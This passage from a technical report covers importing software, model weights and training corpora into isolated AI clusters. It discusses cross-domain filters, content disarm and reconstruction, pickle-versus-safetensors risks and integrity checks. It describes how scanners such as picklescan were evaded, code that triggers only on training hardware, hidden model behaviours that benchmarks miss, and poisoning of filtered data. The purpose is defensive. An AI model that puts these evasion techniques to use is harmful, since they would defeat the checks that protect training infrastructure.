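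Now suppose the server sends a signed 2 GB bundle of Python packages and compiled libraries. The device can verify the signature, check the size, unpack the archives and apply format rules to the package names and version numbers. It can also check a severity score against a short range of acceptable values, but nobody can list the acceptable programs in advance. A filter could reject invalid Python, but a line that deletes a model's checkpoints is as valid as one that saves them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever take a particular action. Scanners can still recognise known malicious code and some new code that resembles it.

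Rebuilding the files would not solve the problem either. NIST calls converting data to a standard form one of the most effective ways to stop malicious content in it. But a rebuilt program has to keep its instructions to work, so it would keep any harmful ones too.

NIST lists executable code that could harm the destination among the content these devices should look for and block. A filter cannot reliably tell harmful code from useful code, so applying this strictly would block all software. NIST therefore allows human review where an automatic decision is impossible. Some transfers into classified networks also require two people to approve them, as Tapley notes in Intelligence Community News. They cannot read two gigabytes of software, so in practice they decide whether to trust whoever signed it.

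Model weights pose a similar problem. In a simple file format, weights are arrays of numbers with a header that describes their size. Checking a file against the format's rules can confirm that it contains nothing else, which rules out code that runs on loading, but the check can't show how the model will behave.

### Section 6603 and public AI models

In the text published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025), Section 6603 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Director of National Intelligence to apply the intelligence agencies' existing AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available models hosted in classified environments.

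The intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another official the Director picks, must also set standards for testing AI models in proportion to their risk. The tests must cover performance, safety, fairness and trustworthiness, among other qualities, in common uses such as machine translation and object recognition. The chief AI officer must also define a secure computing environment where agencies can test models before acquiring them. The environment would work much like a staging area, and the officer can choose its classification level.

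These tests check a model's behaviour, which a format filter cannot do. But a model that translates well in a benchmark could still contain a hidden behaviour that the benchmark never triggers. The section also contains no rules on how the weights should cross into a classified network. It does not require a hash, a signature, a particular file format or any record of the training data, and it sets no deadline for the testing standards.

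Section 6603 explicitly gives officials no authority to make a vendor alter a model to favour a particular viewpoint, and it does not affect government bodies outside the intelligence community. It also places no duties on private AI laboratories that train models for their own use.

Section 6604 of the act orders the removal of DeepSeek's application from national security systems, with exceptions for national security and research. Its definition covers the application and any successor "application or service" but does not mention model weights. An agency that wanted to run a downloaded DeepSeek model offline would therefore have to decide whether the ban applied.

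### What an AI company could use

An AI company can buy cross-domain equipment. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* promotes it to commercial customers, and the defence supplier Mercury Systems lists company data centres and corporate security among its uses. NIST cautions that ordinary commercial products generally lack the strongest filtering capabilities. This is consistent with Adam's count of many commercial products on the approved list, because vendors develop those products mainly for government customers.

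A company should therefore ask whether the version on sale is the one the laboratory tested. The answer may be hard to check, because NIST refers questions about the approved list to an NSA e-mail address. Owl advertises some devices as "RTB-ready", but these are not necessarily on the list.

The listed devices handle some AI imports better than others. Forcepoint's High Speed Guard moves structured files between machines at 9 gigabits per second, and the company designed a separate product for documents such as PDFs, ExecutiveBiz reported when both passed their laboratory assessments. Everfox launched an updated High Speed Guard in August 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Everfox Unveils Updated High Speed Guard*). At 9 gigabits per second, the compressed text of Common Crawl's August crawl would take about 95 minutes to transfer, and the compressed raw pages about 23 hours. These times are optimistic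 because the rating is for structured data, and NIST classes ordinary written text as unstructured. A filter can check that each record in a crawl has a web address, a date and valid characters, but no format rule can distinguish a poisoned paragraph from a harmless one.

Vulnerability notices, job settings and tables of numbers suit these devices much better. A laboratory could send them through strict filters and use a slower route with human approval for software. The filters would need updating because AI developers often change their file formats, and each changed filter should be retested.

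A company could also approve a device itself. It could use NIST's public controls as a checklist, hire outside specialists to attack the device, and test it again after every change. This would be useful but not equivalent to government approval, because the company would lack the detailed Raise the Bar requirements and much of NSA's knowledge of how foreign governments attack such devices. The executive who decides whether to accept the risk might also be responsible for the training schedule, so the company should give that decision to someone else. Buying a device that has passed the government's laboratory assessment would provide stronger evidence about the product, but the company would still have to test its own rules and installation.

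The same defence act may eventually narrow the gap in knowledge. Section 6601 directs NSA to develop security guidance for protecting AI technology from theft by foreign states. The guidance must also cover sabotage and weaknesses in the supply chain. NSA may share it with private companies but can classify parts of it, so companies without cleared staff may not see everything.

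## How Britain and Australia inspect files before import

The United States makes its detailed rules for cross-domain devices available only on restricted networks, but Britain and Australia publish much of theirs, which a private laboratory can read and copy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes a design called the "pattern for safely importing data", and the Australian government publishes its rules for carrying files into classified systems.

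In May 2026 Britain's NCSC issued six new principles for cross-domain systems and stopped recommending its older ones for new designs, according to a law firm's summary, Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the centre is also retiring the import pattern and will replace it over time. The basic method will probably survive, because the new guidance also treats a transfer as a series of steps that build confidence in the data. The NCSC wrote the new guidance for organisations whose attackers can find or buy exploits for unknown flaws and chain several together, which makes looking for known malware a weak defence.

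### The British import pattern

The PDF standard runs to about a thousand pages, and a program that reads PDFs has to handle fonts, forms, scripts, compressed images and files embedded in other files. Programs of that size almost always contain flaws. A malicious PDF can exploit one as soon as the program opens it, even if the program opened it only to check whether it was safe, as Everfox points out. The British pattern therefore does the risky reading outside and lets only a much simpler file in. For a PDF, it works like this:

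1. A converter on the low side opens the PDF, extracts the text, images and layout, and writes them in a simple form, such as a list of records that each give a type, a length and a value.
2. The simple form crosses a one-way link.
3. A small checker tests whether each record has the right form and whether its values make sense together. If an image record gives a width of 1,000 pixels and a height of 800, exactly 2,400,000 bytes of colour values must follow.
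4. A builder on the high side writes a new PDF from the approved records. It never opens the original.

Organisations following the pattern should also stop macros and other active code from running on the receiving system, according to *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure from Glasswall, a British maker of file-cleaning software.

If an attacker's PDF takes complete control of the converter, the attacker can send any bytes across the link. But the checker discards everything except well-formed records, so the builder still receives only text, images and layout, which the attacker could have sent in an ordinary PDF.

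An attacker who controls the converter can alter other people's files. The attacker could remove a paragraph from the next document or insert a false number, and the checker would not detect the change. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) says the company's appliance can start a separate process for each file and clear the memory afterwards, so that one file cannot affect the next. A laboratory could also run two converters from different suppliers and compare their output.

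The scheme depends on the checker being too simple to attack. Everfox builds its checker into an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, and puts it between the server that does the extracting and the one that does the rebuilding. On the first version of the device, nobody can change the checking logic without physical access. The device also takes apart embedded files and removes any it cannot convert.

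A checker can also contain mistakes. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, Bratus draws on a research programme on document formats at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and recommends that engineers write an exact model of a format and generate the checking code from it automatically. *Smooks DFDL Filter in a Cross Domain Solution* (2021), by a software developer named Claude, gives a small example for a military image format. The program tests each image against a published description of the format. It takes valid images apart and reassembles them for the high side, and writes the raw bytes of invalid ones to a separate file for a person to examine. This filter is cheap and open to inspection, but it reads the complex format directly in general-purpose software, so a flaw in that software would expose the high side more than it would in the full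 British pattern.

The simple form must also be limited in what it can express. Glasswall's software can turn the internal structure of a PDF into XML, and a checker that tested only the XML's grammar would accept an accurate description of a malicious structure. Glasswall's design cleans the file before conversion and again after rebuilding, which should catch many such cases. But both cleanings use the same engine, so an attack that works on one copy might work on the other.

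### Australia's rules for manual transfers

The Australian rules deal more with people and procedures than with software design. The current version, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026), is dated June 9 and forms part of the Information Security Manual. Anyone who imports data by hand, such as on a portable drive, must scan it for malicious and active content. Staff must quarantine any file that fails the scan until someone reviews it and decides whether to release it.

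Staff also log every import. The manual suggests recording who authorised the transfer, what moved, from where to where, when, why and how. Staff must check part of the log at least once a month, and all of it for systems that hold Secret or Top Secret data. These checks are meant to catch abuse of transfer rights and unusual patterns that may indicate an attack.

An imported file that passes its scan needs no further approval. The manual requires review and a digital signature from a trustworthy source only for exports from Secret and Top Secret systems, where the main worry is a leak. An AI laboratory has reason to require a second person's approval for imports too, because a bad driver or dataset could ruin a training run even if nothing leaks.

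The rules are hard to apply to software. A Python package consists of active content, so under a literal reading every package fails the scan and goes to a human reviewer. New Zealand's rules are stricter. GCSB requires agencies to block all executables and active content from entering domains classified Confidential or higher, which would leave no ordinary route for a software update.

Australia has also dropped a check that resembled the British approach. Until December 2022, staff who imported data by hand into Secret and Top Secret systems had to confirm that it followed the rules of its format, according to *ISM-0658*, a page on an unofficial site that tracks changes to the manual. Transfers through gateways and cross-domain solutions still have their own content-filtering rules.

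### A drive's route through a media kiosk

Laboratories that carry files in by hand often use a media kiosk, a dedicated station that scans removable drives before anyone plugs them into protected machines. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) covers most of the steps, though it is meant for factories and power stations and doesn't mention kiosks by name. A laboratory could apply the advice to a driver update as follows.

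The technician takes a drive from a locked cupboard. The laboratory bought it, and its label shows who may use it and on which network. The technician reformats it, copies the driver onto it from the low side and notes the driver's hash. Autorun is turned off at the kiosk, because it starts programs when someone inserts a drive. The kiosk opens the drive in read-only mode, logs the technician's name and the drive's serial number, and scans the files with up-to-date malware signatures.

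If the files pass, the technician takes the drive inside, write-protects it and plugs it into the one machine that accepts drives. That machine raises an alert on insertion and recomputes the hash before anyone installs the driver. Afterwards the technician scans the drive again and reformats it before anyone uses it elsewhere. A more cautious laboratory would have the kiosk copy approved files to a second drive that stays inside, so no drive could carry secrets back out.

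The kiosk checks the files on a drive but not the drive's electronics. In 2014 researchers showed that a USB stick with altered firmware could pose as a keyboard and type commands. Reformatting doesn't remove such firmware, which is one reason NIST advises treating drives from other people as untrusted. Write-once optical discs avoid the problem because they contain no processor, but the largest hold only 128 gigabytes.

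Speed is rarely an obstacle for software updates. OPSWAT's *Cross Domain Solutions* reports that the company's kiosk processes more than 13,000 files a minute. At that rate, a million files would take about 77 minutes, though the actual time depends heavily on file size and how many archives the scanner has to unpack.

### Scanning, test machines and reconstruction

Kiosks and staging areas use three main methods to inspect a file. Signature scanning compares the file with patterns from known malware. A test machine, often called a sandbox, opens or runs the file and records what it does. Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) extracts the permitted content and builds a new file from it. The British pattern is a strict form of CDR that splits the work between separate machines.

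| Method | Finds or removes | Misses | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature scanning | Malware that matches a known pattern | New malware, and old malware that someone has altered enough | Nothing, though false alarms delay good files |
| Test machine | Harmful actions during the test, including those of new malware | Code that waits, recognises the test machine or needs a trigger | Nothing, but each file takes time |
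| CDR | Everything outside the permitted content, known or unknown | Harm in the permitted content itself | Macros, attachments and sometimes layout; also the original hash and signature |

Isolation weakens signature scanning because someone must import the new signatures too. Laboratories can reduce this problem by scanning files in the staging area, where signature updates arrive sooner.

Test machines can miss malicious code that activates only under certain conditions, which is a particular problem for AI. An attacker who wants to damage a training cluster can write code that does nothing until it finds eight graphics processors and a large file of model weights. A test machine with neither would record normal behaviour. The laboratory could add a graphics processor and a dummy set of weights, but it cannot reproduce every condition the attacker might choose.

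CDR does not need to recognise an attack to remove it. Everfox's conversion software, for example, deliberately does not try to detect malicious content, and records only files it fails to extract or rebuild. A laboratory that relied on CDR alone might receive malicious PDFs every week without learning that somebody was attacking it. Running a scanner as well gives the security team some chance of noticing.

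### Laboratory tests of CDR

Independent laboratories have given CDR very high scores. OPSWAT (2026) announced in September that its CDR product had sanitised every case in a test by AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, which used more than 300 cases in about 50 file formats. OPSWAT counts this as its third perfect protection result, after tests by SE Labs and SecureIQLab. For SE Labs' *Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)*, testers examined whether the product accurately removed threats hidden in common formats such as office documents, web pages and archives. For SecureIQLab's *OPSWAT CDR Report Q3 2024* (2024), testers also set out to check whether files still worked.

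The samples are small for such strong scores. If the 300 cases were a random sample of attacks, a perfect result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%. Spread across fifty formats, they provide only about six cases per format, and six successes out of six are consistent with a failure rate of almost 40% for that format. Real attackers also choose the cases most likely to work. All three results concern a single vendor's product, so they are weak evidence about CDR in general.

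In a pilot, the US cybersecurity agency CISA passed e-mail attachments through three CDR products in sequence. This cut risky content by more than 98% compared with a scanner that did not run the files, according to *New Study From Cisa Cdr Reduces Risk Content In Files By 98* by Sasa Software, which sells CDR software. The CISA official who described the results said the products worked well alone but much better in sequence, which supports using more than one supplier. Risky content may include harmless macros, so the figure isn't the share of attacks stopped.

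Academic evidence is more limited. *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of RTF Files a Zero File Trust Methodology*, a peer-reviewed paper, criticizes the literature for praising CDR without examining in detail how it works or what its drawbacks are. It measures protection and visual quality, but only for RTF, an old word-processor format.

### Documents, images and data tables

CDR works well for PDFs of research papers, because the researcher wants the text and figures, and the converter can leave out scripts, links and attachments. If the paper is for pretraining, the laboratory can skip the last step of the British pattern and put the checked text straight into the dataset, since a language model trains on text and nobody inside needs a PDF. Glasswall reports that one large UK government agency used its CDR to bring terabytes of data from an isolated network into a secure one within days,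 instead of scanning every file on a separate computer.

A JPEG image also converts easily. The converter decodes it into a grid of colour values, and the checker multiplies width by height by three and confirms that the file has exactly that many bytes. A 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph takes up 36 megabytes as a grid, perhaps ten times as much as the JPEG, and a million of them would take eight hours to send over a 10 gigabit per second link. Most image models train on smaller pictures, so the laboratory can shrink the images first. At 512 by 512 pixels, the same million would take about ten and a half minutes.

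Rebuilding the JPEG compresses the picture a second time and slightly changes its colours. A lossless format such as PNG avoids this. Neither method removes a message or pattern hidden in the colours, because the colours are the permitted content.

Parquet, a format that many AI datasets use, stores a table column by column, with compressed data and an index at the end. A Parquet file contains no program, but the software that reads it can have flaws. In April 2025 the Apache Parquet project disclosed a flaw in one of its Java libraries that could let a malicious file run code on the machine reading it. A converter in the staging area would read the original file, keeping that risk outside the cluster. For a table of web pages, it could write each row as an address, a date and text. The checker would confirm that the date exists and the text uses valid characters, and the builder would write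 a new Parquet file. The text would cross unchanged, including anything that would teach a model something harmful.

### Packages and model weights

A Python package usually arrives as a wheel, a ZIP archive of source code and compiled libraries. CDR can rebuild the archive and remove stray files, but the package needs its code to work, so CDR has to keep the code and any attack in it. Each wheel also lists hashes of its files, so even a small change to a file creates a mismatch.

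OPSWAT recommends a different method for packages, containers and firmware. The staging area makes two copies of the package and wraps both, using encryption or a similar transformation, so that neither can run. Analysts unwrap one copy in a sealed environment, where they can scan and run it, while the other stays wrapped. If the analysis finds nothing, only the verdict "clean" leaves the sealed environment, and the second copy goes to the cluster with its contents unchanged. The wrapping prevents accidents while the analysis is under way but doesn't improve the analysis.

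Model weights can contain code that runs when they are loaded, or only data, depending on the file format. Older PyTorch models use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and some of the instructions can call any Python function, so loading the file runs a program that its author wrote. Checking that the file is valid pickle doesn't help, because a malicious pickle can also be valid. *MID-077*, advice on this class of formats from the American research organisation MITRE, recommends verifying a signature before loading such data and using simpler formats where possible.

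Safetensors is a simpler format that the AI company Hugging Face developed for this purpose. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each array of numbers with its type, its dimensions and its position in the file. The rest of the file is the numbers. An array of 4,096 by 4,096 two-byte numbers must fill exactly

4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes.

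A checker can confirm this for every array, and can also confirm that the arrays don't overlap or leave gaps where something could be hidden. The checker needs only a few hundred lines of code and never has to run anything from the file.

The British pattern works well for weights that exist only as a pickle. A disposable machine in the staging area loads the pickle and writes the weights as safetensors, and only the new file goes forward for checking. Any malicious code in the pickle runs only on that machine. The conversion also preserves every number exactly, which CDR cannot guarantee for a JPEG. The code could still make the converter write altered weights, but an attacker could have put those weights in the pickle to begin with.

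PyTorch also offers a restricted loader that refuses most function calls in a pickle, and made it the default in early 2025. That April, its developers disclosed a flaw in earlier versions that let a malicious file run code even in restricted mode. Safetensors gives stronger protection because the format cannot represent function calls. Some models also come with Python files that define their structure, and a laboratory should inspect those as it would any package.

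### Why origin checks come before conversion

Like any sanitising, CDR invalidates the publisher's hash and signature, so the staging area has to check them first. This order also protects the staging area. Computing a hash only reads a file's bytes, without interpreting fonts or unpacking archives, so a malicious PDF has almost nothing to exploit. A file that fails the check never reaches the software that does interpret and unpack files, which is easier to exploit.

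When the laboratory signs the converted file, it can also record both hashes in the transfer log. If the publisher later withdraws the original, staff can use the record to find the converted version inside the cluster.

This conflict between conversion and signatures is limited in practice. Software publishers often sign their releases, but CDR cannot handle software, so conversion does not affect those signatures. Web pages and images almost never carry a signature, so converting them destroys little evidence. The main exceptions are signed documents and datasets published with hashes, and the laboratory can keep the originals of these in the staging area.

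### Attacks on the scanner

A scanner opens every suspicious file, often with wide access to the machine it runs on. In June 2025 Cisco fixed a memory flaw in ClamAV, a popular open-source antivirus scanner, that could have let a malicious PDF crash the scanner or run code on its machine. The flaw affected only installations set to scan files of about a gigabyte or larger. A laboratory that imports datasets and containers might well need that setting, though few offices would choose it.

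An attacker can also get a malicious file past a scanner without taking over the scanner. Hugging Face uses picklescan to look for dangerous instructions in pickle files. In 2025, researchers at the security companies Sonatype and JFrog reported several ways to evade it. In some, a changed file extension or slight damage to an archive made picklescan skip the file or stop with an error, while PyTorch still loaded the file. In January 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits fixed gaps in its pickle checker, Fickling, which had not treated several risky Python modules as unsafe.

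Some of the picklescan attacks worked because the scanner and the loader read the same bytes differently. Bratus proposes generating file-reading software from a single exact model of the format, which would reduce such disagreements if both programs used it. A laboratory can act sooner by rejecting any file that causes an error in the scanner and by banning pickle files from the cluster.

Scanners should run on disposable machines in the staging area, with no connection to the high side. OPSWAT's sealed environment does much of this, but it still has to send out a verdict. An attacker who controls the scanner can make it report "clean", and the copy of the file awaiting that verdict will then enter the cluster with its malicious code intact. The laboratory can make this attack harder by requiring two unrelated scanners on separate machines to agree, and by requiring a valid signature from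 the publisher.

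## Moving a web-crawl corpus of petabytes

Inspecting files one at a time takes too long for pretraining data. A kiosk that scans 13,000 files a minute would take 114 days to scan the 2.14 billion pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl if each page were a separate file. A laboratory that wants a decade of such crawls has to decide how much to bring in, how to move it, and how to check that it arrived intact.

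### FineWeb's size at each stage

FineWeb is an English-language corpus that Hugging Face built from Common Crawl. Its developers published their method and how much text was left after the main steps, details that most AI companies keep secret. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the first release, which drew on 96 crawls.

The Hugging Face team started from Common Crawl's raw pages because the ready-made text that Common Crawl also offers contained too many menus and too much boilerplate. Test models trained on that text scored worse than models trained on text the team extracted itself. The first filter removed adult sites, pages that a language classifier scored below 0.65 for English, and pages with repetitive or poor text. This left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates reduced that to 20 trillion, and further quality filters to 15 trillion,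 which take up 44 terabytes on disk according to *FineWeb*.

| Stage | Tokens | Approximate size | Time at 10 Gb/s | Time at 100 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pages from 96 crawls, compressed | not published | 9 PB | 83 days | 8.3 days |
| Common Crawl's ready-made text, compressed | not published | 620 TB | 5.7 days | 14 hours |
| Extracted text after the first filter | 36 trillion | 106 TB | 23 hours | 2.3 hours |
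| After removal of duplicates | 20 trillion | 59 TB | 13 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Final text | 15 trillion | 44 TB | 9.8 hours | 59 minutes |
| Final text as two-byte tokens | 15 trillion | 30 TB | 6.7 hours | 40 minutes |

Only the token counts and the 44 terabytes are published figures. The first two sizes are estimates, calculated by multiplying the size of the August 2026 crawl by 96. They are probably too high because many older crawls were smaller. The sizes after the first filter and after deduplication are calculated at 2.9 bytes per token, the ratio in the final release.

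The last row depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens and gives each a number. GPT-2's tokenizer has 50,257 tokens, so each number fits in two bytes. Many newer tokenizers have more than 65,536, which is too many for two bytes, so developers often store each number in four. The same 15 trillion tokens would then take 60 terabytes, more than the compressed text. Importing the compressed text and tokenizing it inside the environment therefore often means moving less data, and researchers can change the tokenizer later without another import.

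FineWeb has grown since its first release to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). Each new crawl adds little to the total. FineWeb's Hugging Face page lists 419.6 gigabytes for June 2025, while the compressed raw pages of the August 2026 crawl come to about 93 terabytes, over 200 times as much. A laboratory that trains in many languages would keep a larger share of each crawl.

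Images and video take up far more space than text. LAION-5B, a public image dataset from 2022, has 5.85 billion entries, and the pictures would fill 585 terabytes at 100 kilobytes each. The dataset contains only captions and web addresses, so someone outside the isolated cluster would have to download the pictures first. An hour of high-definition video at five megabits per second takes up 2.25 gigabytes, so ten million hours would fill 22.5 petabytes and take 208 days to send at 10 gigabits per second. Compressing the video to one megabit per second before import would cut the transfer time to about 42 days.

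### Links and scanners

One petabyte is 8 × 10^15 bits. At a sustained 10 gigabits per second it takes

8 × 10^15 ÷ 10^10 = 800,000 seconds,

or about 9.3 days, and at 100 gigabits per second about 22 hours. "Sustained" is a demanding condition, because the disks at both ends have to keep up day and night. Extra data to repair packet loss on a one-way link also takes a share. If a 10 gigabit link carried useful data at 62% of its rated speed, as the most reliable fast setting did in Story and den Besten's one-gigabit tests, the petabyte would take 15 days.

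Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre call moving petabyte-scale datasets to external clouds "often untenable" (*Beyond Pre-Training*, 2026). A dedicated 100 gigabit line would move a petabyte in about a day, but few organisations have one to spare, and the destination also needs enough storage for the data.

Scanning can easily take longer than sending. Suppose one machine can unpack and scan 200 megabytes per second, though the actual rate will vary greatly with the scanner and the files. It would take 58 days to process a petabyte. The staging area would need seven such machines to keep up with a 10 gigabit link and 63 to keep up with a 100 gigabit one.

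A scanner has to read the raw crawl in expanded form, so the compressed size understates the work. The August crawl's 85 tebibytes of compressed pages are part of an archive that expands to 360 tebibytes, which would take one machine 23 days to scan. A hundred machines would need about 22 days to scan 96 crawls of that size. FineWeb's final text expands to about 60 terabytes, at roughly four bytes per token, and one machine could scan it in three and a half days.

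Malware scanning is also less useful for plain text than for raw pages, which can contain scripts and other active content. For text, a simple format check is more useful and usually faster.

### Filtering outside or inside

Given these sizes, the main decision in a bulk import is where to filter the data. A laboratory that filters on the low side can import 44 terabytes instead of nine petabytes, about one two-hundredth as much. It can run the filtering in Amazon's cloud, where Common Crawl keeps its archive. Low-side filtering also keeps the programs that parse billions of untrusted web pages outside the isolated environment, as in the British import pattern.

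But whoever controls the outside machines controls the training data. An intruder there could delete every page on a subject, change a few sentences or add new documents. The laboratory would then sign the altered corpus, and every later hash check would pass. Downloading FineWeb already processed carries the same risk, except that the intruder would be on Hugging Face's machines.

Filtering inside the environment avoids relying on those machines. The laboratory imports the raw archives, checks them against the publisher's hashes if those are available, and runs its own filtering programs. This requires several petabytes of storage and many ordinary processors inside, and the laboratory has to defend the software that reads the raw pages. Filtering inside does not make the pages more trustworthy.

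Researchers also change their minds about filters. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 test models, using about 80,000 hours of GPU time, to choose theirs. They first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, which left only four trillion tokens, and models trained on the result hardly improved. In one crawl from 2013, the 10% they had kept was worse than the 90% they had removed, with more advertisements and keyword lists. Removing duplicates within each crawl separately worked better and left 20 trillion tokens.

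A laboratory that had imported only the four-trillion-token version would have had to go back for the rest. If it had imported the 36 trillion tokens left after the first filter, it could have run all these experiments inside. That text would take up about 106 terabytes and take about a day to transfer over a 10-gigabit link. Importing the text after the first filter is probably the best compromise for most text corpora, because it shrinks the import by a factor of about 85 and still lets researchers make the choices they revise most often inside the environment. A better extraction program would require another import of about the same size.

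#### Checking the outside machines

The laboratory can check part of the outside work by repeating it. The August crawl's raw pages come in 100,000 files of a little under a gigabyte each. The outside machines process all of them and sign a list of the results. The laboratory waits for the signed list before choosing 1,000 of the raw files at random, then brings them in and runs the same programs on them inside. These files total 0.93 terabytes and take about 12 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second.

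If an intruder altered the results from 1,000 of the 100,000 files, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. If the intruder altered 100, the chance would be

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 63%.

If the intruder altered only one, the chance of detecting it would be 1%. Sampling therefore deters large-scale tampering but would usually miss a few planted documents, which may be enough for a poisoning attack.

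Sampling also cannot check the removal of duplicates, because that step compares pages across the whole crawl. FineWeb's method, called MinHash, takes every sequence of five words in a page and reduces the page to 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight. If two pages have any group in common, the program treats them as duplicates. For two pages that share a fraction s of their sequences, the probability of this is

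1 − (1 − s^8)^14,

which is about 5% when s is 0.5, 77% when it is 0.75 and almost 100% when it is 0.9. The program then keeps one page from each cluster of duplicates at random, so an intruder could quietly choose which version survives.

A second team could repeat the process on separate machines under different administrators and compare the hashes of the results. The hashes will match only if both teams use the same software versions and the same random seed. To tamper with the results undetected, an intruder would have to compromise both sets of machines in the same way.

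### Sending drives

Couriers are fast, but filling and emptying the drives takes time. Take hard drives that hold 20 terabytes and read or write 250 megabytes per second. A petabyte fills 50 of them, and each takes 22 hours to write. Staff should read every drive back before it leaves, which takes another 22 hours, and the receiving site needs 22 more to copy the data off and compute its hashes. With n drives of capacity C and speed r, and room to connect p at a time, the total is

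T = 3 × ⌈n/p⌉ × C/r + journey time,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of batches. If the laboratory can connect all 50 drives at once and the journey takes a day, the petabyte arrives and passes its checks in 3.8 days. With room for only ten at a time, it takes 15 days, longer than sending it over a 10 gigabit link.

Reading 50 drives at once also produces 100 gigabits per second, so the receiving machines need internal connections as fast as the line the drives were meant to replace. Hard drives therefore suit laboratories that have fast equipment at both ends but no fast line between them.

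#### The Malaysian suitcases

In March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese company flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each, according to the Wall Street Journal report *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases* (Huang and Lin, 2025). The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model on about 300 rented servers. The servers had Nvidia chips, which US rules made hard to get in China. The engineers spread the drives over four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs. They later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. Malaysia's government was verifying the reports a week later, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

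Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* took the figure to mean 80 terabytes per drive, or 4.8 petabytes in total. The Journal's wording fits a total of 80 terabytes much better, which is about 1.3 terabytes per drive. No hard drive on sale at the time held close to 80 terabytes.

The company's engineers decided to fly because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. Eighty terabytes takes 18 hours to send at 10 gigabits per second and 74 days at 100 megabits per second, so they presumably expected a slow international connection. Tom's Hardware reports that they also wanted to avoid attention.

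They also spent more than eight weeks before the flight preparing the data and adjusting the training program, much longer than copying the drives would have taken, because they knew that major changes would be difficult afterwards. If each import into an isolated cluster needs weeks of approvals, researchers have the same incentive to prepare in advance, and those who expect long waits will try to bring in more than they need.

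#### Cloud companies' transfer services

Cloud companies have moved away from very large physical shipments. Amazon retired Snowmobile, a lorry that carried up to 100 petabytes, in 2024, and closed its suitcase-sized Snowball devices to new customers in November 2025. It now directs new customers to online transfer, partner companies or its Data Transfer Terminals (rooms with fast connections where customers plug in their own drives). At the end of 2025, Microsoft still offered its Data Box devices, which hold up to 525 terabytes, and Google still offered its Transfer Appliance, which holds up to 300 terabytes.

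These services mainly carry data into the provider's own data centres. They can help a laboratory gather licensed video or images in a cloud staging area, but a laboratory with its own isolated building has to arrange the final transfer into it. A rented device also arrives with somebody else's software and firmware, so staff should not connect it directly to the high side.

### Hash lists and hash trees

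NVIDIA's *Air-Gapped Environment Deployment*, a set of instructions for its model-training software, describes the simplest integrity check. Staff pack the models and datasets into one compressed archive on a connected machine, compute its SHA-256 hash, carry both into the isolated environment, and recompute the hash before unpacking. This detects accidental damage, but because the hash is unsigned, a courier could replace both it and the archive without being detected.

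A single hash also works badly at this scale. Manufacturers commonly rate large hard drives at no more than one unrecoverable read error per 10^15 bits. A petabyte is eight times that, so at the rated limit a full read would produce eight errors on average, and the chance of none would be

e^(−8) ≈ 0.03%.

Most drives do better than their rating, but one bad sector will make the check fail, and a single hash doesn't show where the damage is.

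A signed list of file hashes solves both problems. For the 100,000 raw files of one crawl, a list of names, sizes and hashes takes up about 20 megabytes. The laboratory signs the list once. On the high side, staff first verify the signature, then hash each file and compare the result with the list. They also look for files missing from either the delivery or the list. The list should carry a date and a serial number, or an attacker could substitute last month's delivery along with its validly signed list.

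Hashing the data is quick if the laboratory spreads the work across many processor cores. One core hashing a gigabyte per second would need 11.6 days for a petabyte, but 32 cores would need under nine hours, provided the disks can supply the data fast enough.

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, finds damage more precisely. The sender divides the data into blocks, hashes each block, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. For four blocks A, B, C and D, the top of the tree is

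H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) ).

The sender signs only this top hash. To check block A, the receiver needs the block itself, the hash of B and the combined hash of C and D. If the receiver can compute the signed top hash from these, block A is intact, even if C and D have not arrived yet.

A petabyte divides into 250 million blocks of four megabytes, so the tree has 28 levels. Checking a block takes 28 extra hashes, or 896 bytes. The table shows how much data the laboratory would have to resend if read errors occurred in eight different places.

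| Method | Smallest unit it can check | Data to send again |
|---|---|---|
| One hash for one archive | 1 PB | 1 PB |
| Signed list of one-gigabyte files | 1 GB | 8 GB |
| Hash tree with four-megabyte blocks | 4 MB | 32 MB |

A tree also makes it easy to resume an interrupted transfer. The receiving program records each block that has passed, and after a power cut it continues from the first one that hasn't. Over a data diode, a person has to take the list of damaged blocks to the low side.

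Entire drives can fail too. If each of 50 drives has a 0.5% chance of failing in transit, at least one will fail in about 22% of shipments. Erasure coding helps with this as it does with lost packets. With two repair drives for every ten data drives, the laboratory can rebuild any two failed drives in each group of twelve on arrival. This makes the shipment 20% larger, which is often better than waiting for a second courier.

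### Encryption, couriers and Los Alamos

Encrypting a drive protects its contents if somebody steals it. The laboratory should send the key by a separate route, so that the courier never has both the drive and the key. Encryption matters less for a public web crawl than for licensed books or private code, although a competitor who obtained a filtered crawl would learn which pages the laboratory chose to keep.

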